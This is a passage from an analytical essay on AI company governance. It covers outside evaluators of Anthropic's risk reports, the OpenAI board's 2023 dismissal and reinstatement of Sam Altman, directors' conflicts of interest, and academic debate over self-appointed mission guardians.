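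The researchers warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. An OpenAI research leader replied in an internal memo that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR. That has not happened so far, since METR is part of the pilot that OpenAI announced in November.

California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, protects safety staff who report catastrophic risks to the state's attorney general, the federal government or people with authority inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports and their responses with directors at least every three months. They don't have to share a report with a director accused of wrongdoing in it. Boards therefore get regular information without relying on chance meetings,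 but a model could be released before directors see a report about it.

The law might not have protected Korbak, because it doesn't list outside evaluators among the people employees may report to. It also doesn't prevent a company from dismissing someone for a genuine and unrelated breach of its rules. An employee with a concern may therefore be safer using the anonymous channel, even if an open conversation with a director would be more useful.

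### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluator can tell directors how someone who doesn't work at the company reads the same evidence. METR did this kind of work at Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen people and studied internal data. METR accepted no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models.

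The main question was how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

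Anthropic published a *Risk Report* (2026) in August and gave METR a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

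This was true, since 1.97 is below two, but it was a significant understatement because readers of the public report could easily have thought that Anthropic was comfortably short of its threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended stock market filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

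Anthropic's directors could have known most of this in August if they had read the private report. There is no public record of which version they received. If they saw only the public one, METR's review would have corrected their impression about three months later. Even if they read the private version, they might have accepted management's interpretation of a figure so close to the threshold, and METR gave them an informed reason to question it.

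In *Anthropic Risk Report*, his commentary on the August document, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's Trust can request such an external review itself but had not done so. METR's work went ahead by agreement with the company instead. If a board or trust relies on such agreements, management may be less keen on a review when it expects an unwelcome result.

Anthropic also had the right to remove confidential information from METR's findings. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern about publication, but it doesn't apply to directors, who already have a duty to keep the company's secrets and could ask METR for the full version.

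Evaluators work under different terms even at the same company. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, although it removed nothing. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could test its reasoning but could not look for facts it left out. METR's longer investigation was much more useful for a director worried about what management hasn't mentioned.

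The rules for financial auditing are stronger. American law requires a listed company's audit committee, whose members must be independent, to hire the auditor, set its pay and oversee its work. The committee must also have a procedure for receiving confidential complaints from employees about accounting. No comparable federal law makes AI evaluators answer to directors. Boards could voluntarily have their safety committees choose the evaluator, decide what it examines and receive its full findings before management edits them.

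## The power to dismiss the chief executive: OpenAI in November 2023

In autumn 2023, four of OpenAI's directors concluded that they could no longer believe Altman. With no outside evaluator to consult, they relied on their own dealings with him and on the accounts of two senior colleagues, Sutskever and Murati. They dismissed him on 17 November, and he returned five days later. This is the only known case of safety-affiliated directors helping to dismiss the chief executive of a leading AI company. The evidence from Musk's lawsuit fits a dispute about honesty better than it fits the common account of cautious directors revolting against an executive who was moving too fast, although several of the alleged falsehoods concerned safety checks.

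### The four directors who voted

Of the board's six members, only Toner and McCauley had ties to safety organisations, and McCauley's tie was slight. Karnofsky was looking for a successor when he left the board, according to the Financial Times' *Helen Toner on the OpenAI coup*, and his former colleague Toner took his place.

Sutskever and D'Angelo had no such ties. But according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, Sutskever helped lead OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on the safety of future models. D'Angelo is therefore the clearer example of a director who voted against Altman and had no professional involvement in AI safety.

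Toner and McCauley cast two of the four votes to dismiss Altman. Sutskever and D'Angelo cast the other two, and neither pair could have dismissed him alone.

The four had not always been united. Toner had co-written a research paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, and Sutskever thought that doing so was close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, he at one point supported asking her to leave the board.

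Altman had tried to remove two of the four, according to extracts from Toner's deposition that Heath published in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*. In April 2023 Altman emailed the directors to say that D'Angelo should probably leave the board, because his company Quora had a product, Poe, that used language models from OpenAI and its competitors. The directors had already agreed that a conflict of interest became unacceptable when someone was closely involved with a company training its own competing models, and Quora wasn't training any. Toner thought Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse, since D'Angelo had become a more active director after seeing a demonstration of GPT-4 in 2022.

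In October, after Toner's paper came out, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should obviously leave the board. McCauley said she had never said so. D'Angelo and Toner therefore had reasons to distrust Altman that were unrelated to how dangerous AI might be.

Toner also testified that Altman had wanted to give several hundred thousand dollars to Will Hurd's election campaign while expecting Hurd to return to the board, which was responsible for supervising Altman. Altman dropped the idea after she, McCauley and D'Angelo objected.

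### Sutskever's memo

Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. He told the lawyers that he hadn't been planning it, because it wasn't feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The departures of 2023 changed that, and he began to discuss his concerns with the three independent directors. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots.

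Sutskever replied with a 52-page memo. On the first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Sutskever thought the right response was to dismiss Altman. He sent the memo only to the independent directors, as a disappearing email, because he feared a leak. If Altman had learned of the discussions, Sutskever said, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever also wrote a similar memo criticising Brockman.

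Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and so did several claims that Sutskever never checked. He wrote that the startup incubator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had heard this from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, and told Sutskever, who didn't ask Lightcap about it. Murati was also his only source for the claim that the payments company Stripe had essentially fired Brockman, and he didn't ask Brockman.

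The memo's most serious claim about safety had the same weakness. Sutskever wrote that Altman had lied to Murati about whether Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, thought GPT-4 Turbo needed a review by the joint safety panel with Microsoft. Sutskever hadn't spoken to Kwon, and he admitted in 2025 that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". The memo suggested people the directors might want to interview, but Sutskever knew of no discussion among the directors about interviewing them.

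The claims were poorly checked but could still be true, and Murati later supported this one in testimony. According to Harrison Dupré's *Under Oath*, she said Altman had wrongly told her that the legal team had cleared a model to skip the panel. She has direct knowledge of what Altman told her, but not of what the lawyers had told him.

The directors had already found out about ChatGPT's launch, the Startup Fund and the missing safety approvals without Sutskever's help. In an interview transcribed in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, Toner said two executives had described their experiences to the directors that October, used the phrase "psychological abuse" and sent documents. The two were almost certainly Sutskever and Murati. Their accounts were not fully independent, because Sutskever took so much of his from Murati.

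### From the vote to Altman's return

On 16 November the four directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive, according to Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. They also removed Brockman from the board. They had told almost nobody in advance except their lawyers. Toner said that Altman would have done everything he could to undermine the board if he had suspected anything.

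Secrecy limited what the board could learn before making its decision. Field and Lopatto summarised Toner's testimony in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, The Verge's live blog of the trial. She testified that the directors gave neither Altman nor Brockman a chance to give his side, didn't look at their personnel files, and didn't consult Microsoft or any other investor.

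Altman testified that the directors told him only that he had not been consistently candid, and refused to explain. He warned them that announcing his dismissal in a blog post would throw the company into chaos, and they replied that it was too late to stop it (Lopatto and Field reported this part of the trial for the same blog). In the post, the board said that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples.

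Some staff resigned. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them about "an evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice. Meanwhile, Altman talked to board members about coming back.

That weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic. Sutskever recalled a board call, probably on the Saturday, in which Toner told the others about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He didn't know which side had made contact first. Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a later call, where Anthropic's leaders were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea, but he remembered the other directors as much more supportive, especially Toner.

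After the deposition became public, Toner wrote that she had not made the call with Anthropic happen, and she disputed Sutskever's recollection that the other directors supported a merger. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition* reproduces her post. In testimony that jurors saw in May 2026, she described the Anthropic idea as "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options".

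The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A director can want to consider a merger without supporting it, and Sutskever hated the idea and may have mistaken the other directors' interest for support. But the directors clearly did consider handing OpenAI to a competitor the day after they dismissed its chief executive.

Sutskever also recalled a meeting at which OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. He said Toner replied with something to the effect that it would be consistent, but put it even more directly. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree with her, but he did not think these were extreme enough.

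Toner has never denied the remark, but she describes a different context. In a December 2023 interview summarised by Fortune (2023), she said an OpenAI lawyer had tried to intimidate her into resigning. In her account, quoted in Futurism's *Fire Squad*, the lawyer argued that "it would be illegal for us not to resign immediately" because the directors would breach their duties if the company fell apart. According to The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"*, she answered that the nonprofit's mission did not by definition require the for-profit company to survive. Sutskever and Toner may be describing the same meeting or two different ones.

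Toner's position was sound in legal principle. She owed her duties to the nonprofit's mission, and OpenAI had said in its 2018 charter that it would consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build safe and beneficial AI. OpenAI also promised in the charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was close to succeeding first, and to help it instead, which makes the talks with Anthropic less surprising.

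It was nevertheless a damaging thing to say to executives who were trying to hold the company together, and a weak argument in the circumstances. If OpenAI had collapsed that week, most of its researchers would probably have gone to Microsoft and continued the same work at a company with no nonprofit above it. The collapse would have hurt the mission unless they had gone somewhere more careful.

On the Sunday, the board issued a second statement. It stood by its decision and said that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined its ability to supervise the company, but still gave no examples. That night it replaced Murati as interim chief executive with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video streaming site Twitch. Microsoft offered to hire Altman, Brockman and everyone else who wanted to leave.

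By the Monday, most of the staff had signed a letter threatening to accept Microsoft's offer, and more than 750 eventually signed. Murati signed first, although she had given the directors much of their evidence. She had exchanged 78 text messages with Altman over the previous 14 hours, and told him that the directors didn't care if everyone quit and simply didn't want his "hand on agi". OpenAI uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that surpasses people at most economically valuable work.

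Sutskever signed too, which left three of the four directors who had removed Altman defending the decision. Sutskever had expected employees not to feel strongly either way about the removal, and he now believed that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return.

WIRED reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive and an ally of Altman, discussed with colleagues 14 people who might join the board if Altman returned, and that they vetoed at least two. Nadella described their input as suggestions. Late on 21 November, the two sides agreed on a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo.

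Toner and her colleagues won two concessions in return for agreeing to Altman's return as chief executive. He came back without a seat on the board, and the new directors commissioned an outside review of what had happened.

### Did they dismiss him over safety?

Many people assumed so at the time. Vinod Khosla, an early OpenAI investor, publicly blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'". Toner replied that they had not wanted to slow OpenAI down. These are the main statements on the reasons:

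| Evidence | Reason for the dismissal | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Board's announcement, November 2023 | Altman was not consistently candid | No examples |
| Toner's public statements, late 2023 | Lack of trust; the board could not supervise the company | She was defending her own vote |
| Outside review, March 2024 | Breakdown in trust; not product safety or the pace of development | OpenAI published only a summary |
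| Toner's and McCauley's public accounts, May 2024 | Withheld information and false statements, some of them about safety procedures | Both were defending their own votes |
| Sutskever's deposition, October 2025 | Lying, and setting executives against one another | Much of his evidence came from Murati |
| Testimony at the trial, May 2026 | Dishonesty and resistance to oversight | Lawyers chose the questions and the extracts |

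The law firm WilmerHale carried out the review for a committee of Taylor and Summers. According to OpenAI's summary, the old board acted within its broad discretion, but Altman's conduct did not make his removal necessary. Taylor later repeated the finding that the decision to remove Altman was not based on concerns about product safety or security, or the speed of development.

McCauley had doubts about Taylor's independence. Altman had earlier proposed Taylor as a director, and she recalled Taylor telling D'Angelo in an interview that he had known Altman for a long time. Sutskever knew of no reason to question either man's independence. Outsiders can't settle the question without the full report.

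Toner's account matches the review's finding that the dispute was not about dangerous products or reckless speed, though the two differ on almost everything else. Their agreement doesn't settle the matter, because OpenAI and Toner each had a reason to play down safety. OpenAI didn't want customers to think its products were dangerous, and Toner didn't want to look like a zealot who had nearly wrecked a company.

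Sutskever's memo is better evidence, because he wrote it before the dismissal for three private readers and had no public image to protect. The parts that lawyers discussed in his deposition are mostly about lying and bad management. Sutskever complains, for example, that Altman was indecisive in the years before Dario Amodei left, neither accepting nor rejecting Amodei's demands to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever also had a financial reason to protect OpenAI. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) puts his stake at about $7 billion. This makes his criticism of Altman more credible, but not his unflattering memories of Toner, which did not go against his financial interest.

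Safety was a factor in the dismissal because some of Altman's alleged lies were about it. A lawyer read McCauley a list of six incidents, and she confirmed that each had contributed to the decision. Three concerned the safety panel's reviews: the GPT-4 features, the test in India and GPT-4 Turbo. A fourth was Altman's delay in appointing an AI safety expert to the board. The other two were ChatGPT's launch and the remark about Toner that Altman attributed to McCauley.

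The lawyer chose which incidents to list, so the number that involved safety is a poor measure of how much each one mattered to the directors. But this evidence makes it unlikely that safety had nothing to do with the dismissal.

The delay in appointing a safety expert helps to explain the deadlock over empty board seats. The candidates from AI safety included Hendrycks, Christiano, and the researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. Toner testified that Altman stalled and generally proposed people with commercial startup backgrounds instead. If the board had agreed on Christiano in 2023, he would have joined three years earlier than he did, and with a full vote.

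The review's wording is consistent with all of this. Directors can believe a product is safe enough and still object that the chief executive misled them about who had checked it. Toner said in 2024 that inaccurate information had made it basically impossible for the board to know how well OpenAI's safety processes were working. Sutskever said more broadly at the trial that he thought no company could achieve a great aim such as safe AGI if its leader behaved as Altman did.

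The directors therefore probably dismissed Altman because they didn't trust him, and thought trust mattered more at a company building dangerous technology. A bank's directors might well dismiss a chief executive for misleading them about its audits, and they wouldn't need to know about AI to do so. Toner's background may have influenced which statements she checked, since she was the director who reportedly asked for proof of the three safety approvals. But D'Angelo had no such background and drew the same conclusion from the evidence.

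Altman rejects that conclusion. He told the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*), and he blamed the conflict with the board on misunderstandings. Jurors did not have to decide who was right. They found for OpenAI in less than two hours, on the ground that Musk had sued too late, and Musk plans to appeal (KTVU's *Live updates*).

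### Why the decision didn't last

Altman said on a podcast that the board had the legal ability to fire him, but "in practice it didn't quite work", and called this a governance failure in itself. Musk's lawyer raised the remark at the trial, according to California Insider. OpenAI's lawyer then had Altman explain that the old board had itself rehired him and appointed its successors. The directors reversed their own decision because they had run out of ways to defend it, and no court or shareholder overruled them.

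Money was one reason. OpenAI's employees were about to sell some of their shares to investors in a tender offer, which depended on the company staying valuable. When Microsoft was considering hiring the whole team, Lightcap estimated that paying employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's vested shares. OpenAI had fewer than 800 staff, so the lower figure averages more than $30 million each, though the shares were surely divided very unequally.

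Toner gave other reasons. She said staff heard early on that the company would not survive without Altman, that many cared about their colleagues and their work, and that some feared he would retaliate if he returned and they hadn't supported him. She has an obvious interest in this explanation, because it implies that the letter overstated his support. When colleagues can read a petition, it is impossible to tell from the signatures how many people signed out of loyalty, fear or self-interest.

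Microsoft made the staff's threat to resign believable by promising them jobs at once. It also supplied OpenAI's computing power. Under their 2023 agreement, it had rights to all the technology OpenAI had developed apart from AGI, so the team could probably have continued much of its work there. Nadella described Microsoft that week as "below them, above them, around them". By "below" he meant computing power. He testified that he had been trying to reassure customers, but Zilis, the former OpenAI director, found the phrase terrifying. The board legally controlled OpenAI, but it could not stop employees from leaving or make Microsoft take its side.

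The directors' silence made things worse. Nadella said he never got clarity about the lack of candour behind the decision. Murati, who by then wanted Altman back, testified that "the board had not followed a process that could be trusted", as Robertson, Lopatto and Field reported in another part of the live blog. The directors had difficulty explaining the decision partly because their newest evidence came from colleagues of Altman's who had spoken in confidence. But they had witnessed several of the other episodes themselves, and could have told the staff on the first day about the Startup Fund and the missing safety approvals, as Toner told the public six months later. They may have feared that Altman would sue, but he would then have had to answer specific charges.

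The directors also had no successor who would defend the decision. According to Toner, Murati didn't want to be interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" what it had done, and never told her team that her own complaints had been a significant factor. Toner testified that Murati had waited to see which way the wind blew and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati said her concerns had been entirely about management, and that she had wanted Altman to lead clearly and stop undermining her. She may never have thought of them as grounds for dismissing him, and the directors should have found out whether she did before they announced her appointment.

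The need for secrecy explains only some of these failures. Interviewing ten executives would probably have alerted Altman, but the board could have written down its reasons, agreed with Murati on what she would say and planned a call to Nadella while involving hardly anyone new.

### What any board would have faced

A board of bankers would have had the same trouble with the staff's shares and with Microsoft, and would also have been dismissing a popular chief executive when the company was more successful than ever. These problems had little to do with effective altruism or AI safety, and they were probably enough to defeat an unexplained dismissal.

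The four directors also had weaknesses unrelated to their safety ties. Sutskever said the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced in board matters, and he thought they had received poor legal advice. Nadella called it "amateur city". But Sutskever was one of the four, and D'Angelo, who ran a company, had been on the board longer than Toner. When OpenAI's lawyer asked how often Toner and McCauley had come to board meetings in person, Sutskever said he didn't think Toner had come every time. It is ordinary for outside directors in any industry not to attend every meeting in person.

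The affiliated directors weren't the only ones without a financial interest, either. OpenAI's rules required most directors to hold no shares, so D'Angelo could also vote for something that might make the shares worthless. Sutskever was less free to do so because he held equity then worth about $4 billion. He said he hadn't been worried about losing it, but he was the first of the four to change sides.

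Toner and McCauley's affiliations did cause some of the trouble. Without an explanation from the board, observers such as Khosla assumed that effective altruism was the reason for the dismissal. If four ordinary business people had dismissed a chief executive and refused to say why, observers would have been more likely to suspect fraud or misconduct, and that suspicion might have made the staff and Microsoft more cautious about backing him. The affiliated directors therefore had a greater need to publish their reasons, but they published almost none.

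Toner's remark about the mission probably did harm too. The staff quoted it in their letter as evidence that the board was unfit to oversee the company. A director who had spent a career in business would have been less likely to say it, and perhaps to believe it. But willingness to put the mission above the company's survival is a large part of the case for having directors from AI safety organisations.

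The merger talks with Anthropic mattered less to the outcome, since they ended within a day or two and Sutskever opposed them. Another board would probably not have considered a merger with Anthropic so quickly.

D'Angelo's vote suggests that two independent directors without safety ties might well have dismissed Altman on the same evidence if they had held Toner's and McCauley's seats. They would probably have failed as well, unless they had prepared better. A board that tried again now would face much greater financial pressure. Brockman, who is still OpenAI's president, testified in May 2026 that he holds shares worth about $30 billion, more than Lightcap's estimate for the entire staff in 2023.

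## Conflicts of interest, and the case against self-appointed guardians

The merger talks of November 2023 drew attention to the ties between OpenAI's safety-affiliated directors and Anthropic's founders. Those ties were mostly personal, whereas other directors' conflicts of interest are financial and usually give them a reason to favour growth. A more serious objection is that directors who answer to nobody can harm both a company's investors and its mission, even if they have no conflicts of interest.

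### Open Philanthropy and Anthropic's founders

The ties go back to Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017. Open Philanthropy chose its candidates for a partnership based largely on the views of its technical advisers, who included Dario Amodei and Christiano, both then at OpenAI. It also consulted other AI laboratories and safety organisations, and it didn't say whether the two men had assessed OpenAI, but they may have helped to justify a grant to their own employer.

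When Karnofsky joined the board, he began helping to supervise his future brother-in-law, Dario Amodei. Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, later joined OpenAI too, and she and her brother both became vice-presidents. Under Nasdaq's listing rules, which have never applied to OpenAI, a director doesn't count as independent if a spouse or in-law is an executive officer of the company. Karnofsky has since said that he has a financial interest in both OpenAI and Anthropic through his wife.

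Karnofsky's conflict over Anthropic as a competitor was brief, because he left OpenAI's board in 2021, the year the Amodeis founded Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was among Anthropic's first investors, and Karnofsky joined Anthropic's staff in 2025. Toner's connection was weaker. She had worked for Open Philanthropy, whose head, Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president. Neither she nor McCauley is publicly known to have owned Anthropic shares.

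These ties to Anthropic don't explain why the directors wanted Altman to go. D'Angelo had no such connection and also voted to dismiss him. If the ties had distorted the board's judgement, its decisions should have favoured Anthropic, but only the decision to hold merger talks appears to have done so, and those talks began after the dismissal. The ties may have made it easier for the board to consider Anthropic as a partner.

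Outsiders would find it harder to discover such ties today. Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that in August 2017 the organisation generally stopped publishing its staff's relationships with grantees and removed most of its earlier disclosures, partly to protect privacy. Staff who investigate grants must still list their close relationships internally at least once a year. Depending on how serious a conflict is, Open Philanthropy may tell whoever approves the grant, bring in an independent reviewer or remove the staff member from the investigation. These rules are sensible, but the public can't check how well they work.

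### Toner's paper

In October 2023 Toner and two co-authors published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper about how governments and companies can make their promises on AI believable. They argued that a promise is more convincing when whoever makes it has to give something up to keep it. OpenAI had published a long account of GPT-4's risks, but the launch of ChatGPT had pushed its competitors to hurry. Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released a similar product, and so gave up the chance to be first. *Decoding Intentions* treated that delay as a credible sign of restraint.

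The New York Times reported that Altman told colleagues he had reprimanded Toner. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI at the time, and he thought criticism from a director carried a lot of weight. Toner defended the paper as academic work. Altman then raised her removal with Sutskever, using the remark that McCauley denied making.

Altman's complaint was reasonable, but he went too far in acting on it. A regulator or a competitor could quote a director's criticism against the company, and most directors would raise such a point in private first. But Toner gained nothing if readers preferred Anthropic. Her conflict was between her work as a researcher, who should publish candid comparisons, and her role as a director, who is supposed to protect the organisation. These duties overlap more than usual at a nonprofit, because a director's loyalty is to the mission, and an accurate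 comparison of safety practices might serve it. She could have avoided most of the trouble by leaving the passages on OpenAI to her co-authors.

### Christiano's two jobs

Christiano is a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the US Department of Commerce that tests advanced AI models. When the OpenAI Foundation appointed him, it said that in that job he would recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

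The first recusal was probably compulsory, because federal law generally bars officials from working on particular matters that affect the finances of an organisation they serve as directors. The second goes further, which makes sense because a harsh evaluation of a competitor's model could also help OpenAI. But it means the government can no longer use one of its most experienced evaluators to evaluate models. He could still advise on general standards that would affect OpenAI along with everyone else.

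Christiano's recusals cover only his government work. At OpenAI, he sits on the committee that oversees safety, and METR is one of the groups in the company's pilot of outside assessments. METR began as a team within his Alignment Research Center, and he is married to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR. If the committee has to judge METR's work or decide how much access it gets, he should probably leave that decision to Kolter and the other members.

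### The other directors' interests

Several of OpenAI's other directors have business interests connected to OpenAI's. Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which sells AI agents to companies. In February 2024 he promised to recuse himself whenever the interests of Sierra and OpenAI might overlap, but the overlap has grown because OpenAI now also sells agents to companies. Vélez and Vince run banks that are reportedly significant OpenAI customers. Ogunlesi's firm invests in data centres, which OpenAI needs on a very large scale.

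None of this proves that anyone has voted badly. A bank's spending on AI is small compared with its other business, and customers also have reason to want reliable products. But these interests would rarely lead a director to favour a long delay, whereas the safety-affiliated directors' ties could lead them to favour or oppose one.

The Foundation's own wealth creates a less obvious conflict. The Foundation received 26% of OpenAI Group in the restructuring, a stake then worth about $130 billion, and its directors decide which causes the money supports. Sacrificing profit could therefore leave even a director who owns no shares with less money to give away. This applies to Kolter and Christiano too.

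Ellen Aprill's worry that directors could be dazzled by profits applies most to the nine people who sit on both boards. She told Stokel-Walker that the settlement with the attorneys general was better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly to hand out grants. But she said it was very hard to know how well a company is governed when it has to publish so little. Financial conflicts are easier to deal with than personal ones because a director can sell shares or leave the room for a vote, but can't be required to end friendships.

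### Why guardians might do too much

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) object even to mission guardians who have no conflicts of interest. They argue that companies appoint guardians in the belief that directors chosen by investors won't protect society and that independent people can represent it instead. Fried and Reiter call these guardians "agents without principals" because society can't dismiss one who represents it badly.

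A company can encourage its directors to raise profits by paying them in shares. It has no similar way to reward them for pursuing a mission to benefit humanity, because nobody agrees on how to measure the benefit.

Most critics conclude that guardians will do too little, since they gain nothing by resisting investors, founders and staff. Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen, but point out that the same lack of incentives lets guardians do too much. A guardian who is sure of the mission and loses no money when an intervention goes wrong may act rashly, and investors can't replace them. In the worst outcome, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble", guardians hurt investors and also bring about the opposite of what they wanted. Gadinis (2026) explains in teaching slides on corporate law that both failures are possible because a company's legal form gives people committed to a mission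 more freedom but doesn't determine how they use it.

Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They think the first two have already suffered double trouble.

### The Ben & Jerry's case

When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to give the subsidiary an unusual board of eleven directors. Nine were independent and chose their own successors, and Unilever filled the other two seats. The board was responsible for Ben & Jerry's social mission and protecting its brand. Unilever controlled finances and operations and appointed the chief executive.

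This worked for about two decades without a public fight. The directors say they persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Vermont. Then in July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced over Unilever's objections that it would stop selling ice cream in the occupied Palestinian territories and would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Israeli law didn't allow a company to sell in Israel while refusing to sell in the settlements, but the chief executive added a promise to stay in Israel, against the board's wishes.

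At least half a dozen American states told their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. Avi Zinger, the licensee whose sales the directors had wanted to end, sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by making him the permanent owner of the rights to run the business in Israel and the territories.

The directors sued Unilever twice. They won some concessions in a settlement, including $5 million for human rights groups and, later, a promise of $2 million a year for Palestinian almond farmers. The two sides then fought over the donations. In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands. The new parent company imposed a nine-year term limit that removed three directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. The remaining independent directors resigned instead of signing its code of conduct. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court for permission to challenge the changes.

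It is hard to say how much all this cost investors. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the announcement, but acknowledge that it also published disappointing results then. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) puts the loss at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. That period probably includes investors' reaction to Unilever's failed bid for GSK's consumer health business in January 2022, so neither figure isolates the effect of the boycott.

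Fried also has a possible interest. A note on the paper's first page discloses that he has been an expert witness in a private arbitration linked to one of the conflicts it covers, but doesn't name the dispute or the side that hired him. His argument rests mostly on public records, so this is no reason to reject it, but readers should know about his role when they weigh his account of who was to blame.

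### Why Hershey and Novo Nordisk are different

Self-appointed people also control some very successful companies. A charitable trust holds about 80% of the votes at the chocolate maker Hershey, and a foundation controls the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk. Fried and Reiter don't think these cases should reassure OpenAI's investors, because the missions are different:

| Company | Guardians | Mission | Effect of lower profits on the mission |
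|---|---|---|---|
| Hershey | Trustees of the Milton Hershey School Trust | Support a school and its pupils | Less money for the school |
| Novo Nordisk | Novo Nordisk Foundation | Keep the company stable; fund research, diabetes care and charity | Less money for research and charity |
| Ben & Jerry's | Independent directors, until 2026 | Social causes and the brand's integrity | Sometimes a necessary cost |
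| OpenAI | Directors of the OpenAI Foundation | Ensure that advanced AI benefits humanity | Sometimes a necessary cost |
| Anthropic | Trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's benefit | Sometimes a necessary cost |

Hershey's trustees would fail the school if they let the company give up profits for some other cause, so their interests largely match those of investors. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, may have to stop a profitable model because it is dangerous. This distinction is persuasive, but it is less sharp than the table suggests because the OpenAI Foundation also spends what it earns from the company on charity.

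### The opposite theory: amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used the term "amoral drift" in 2017 for the way listed companies gradually give up their social aims. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a company's shares because it plans to let the factories pollute. A shareholder who dislikes pollution may still sell, since one small holding won't decide the outcome. Directors who want to keep control therefore adopt the profitable policy themselves before a bidder appears. One remedy Hart and Zingales suggested was a board that shareholders can't replace, like a charitable foundation's.

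OpenAI and Anthropic also protected their boards from shareholders, but *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that the greater threat comes from "superstakeholders", meaning staff and suppliers who have a stake in future profits and provide something the company can't do without. Shareholders can vote or sell, but OpenAI's engineers could leave together, and Altman had said in 2023 that losing Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse the company. Staff also had a lot to lose. In February 2024, three months after Altman's return, they sold shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

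The chapter suggests giving employees more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if there are accidents. This partly answers the claim that nobody can turn the mission into an incentive, at least for measurable risks. The chapter acknowledges that such awards usually pay out after three years, while the worst dangers might take decades to appear. That objection is weaker now that Christiano puts the risk of losing control of AI within three years at 15%. But a catastrophe on that scale would probably make the shares worthless, so the threat of receiving fewer would add little incentive.

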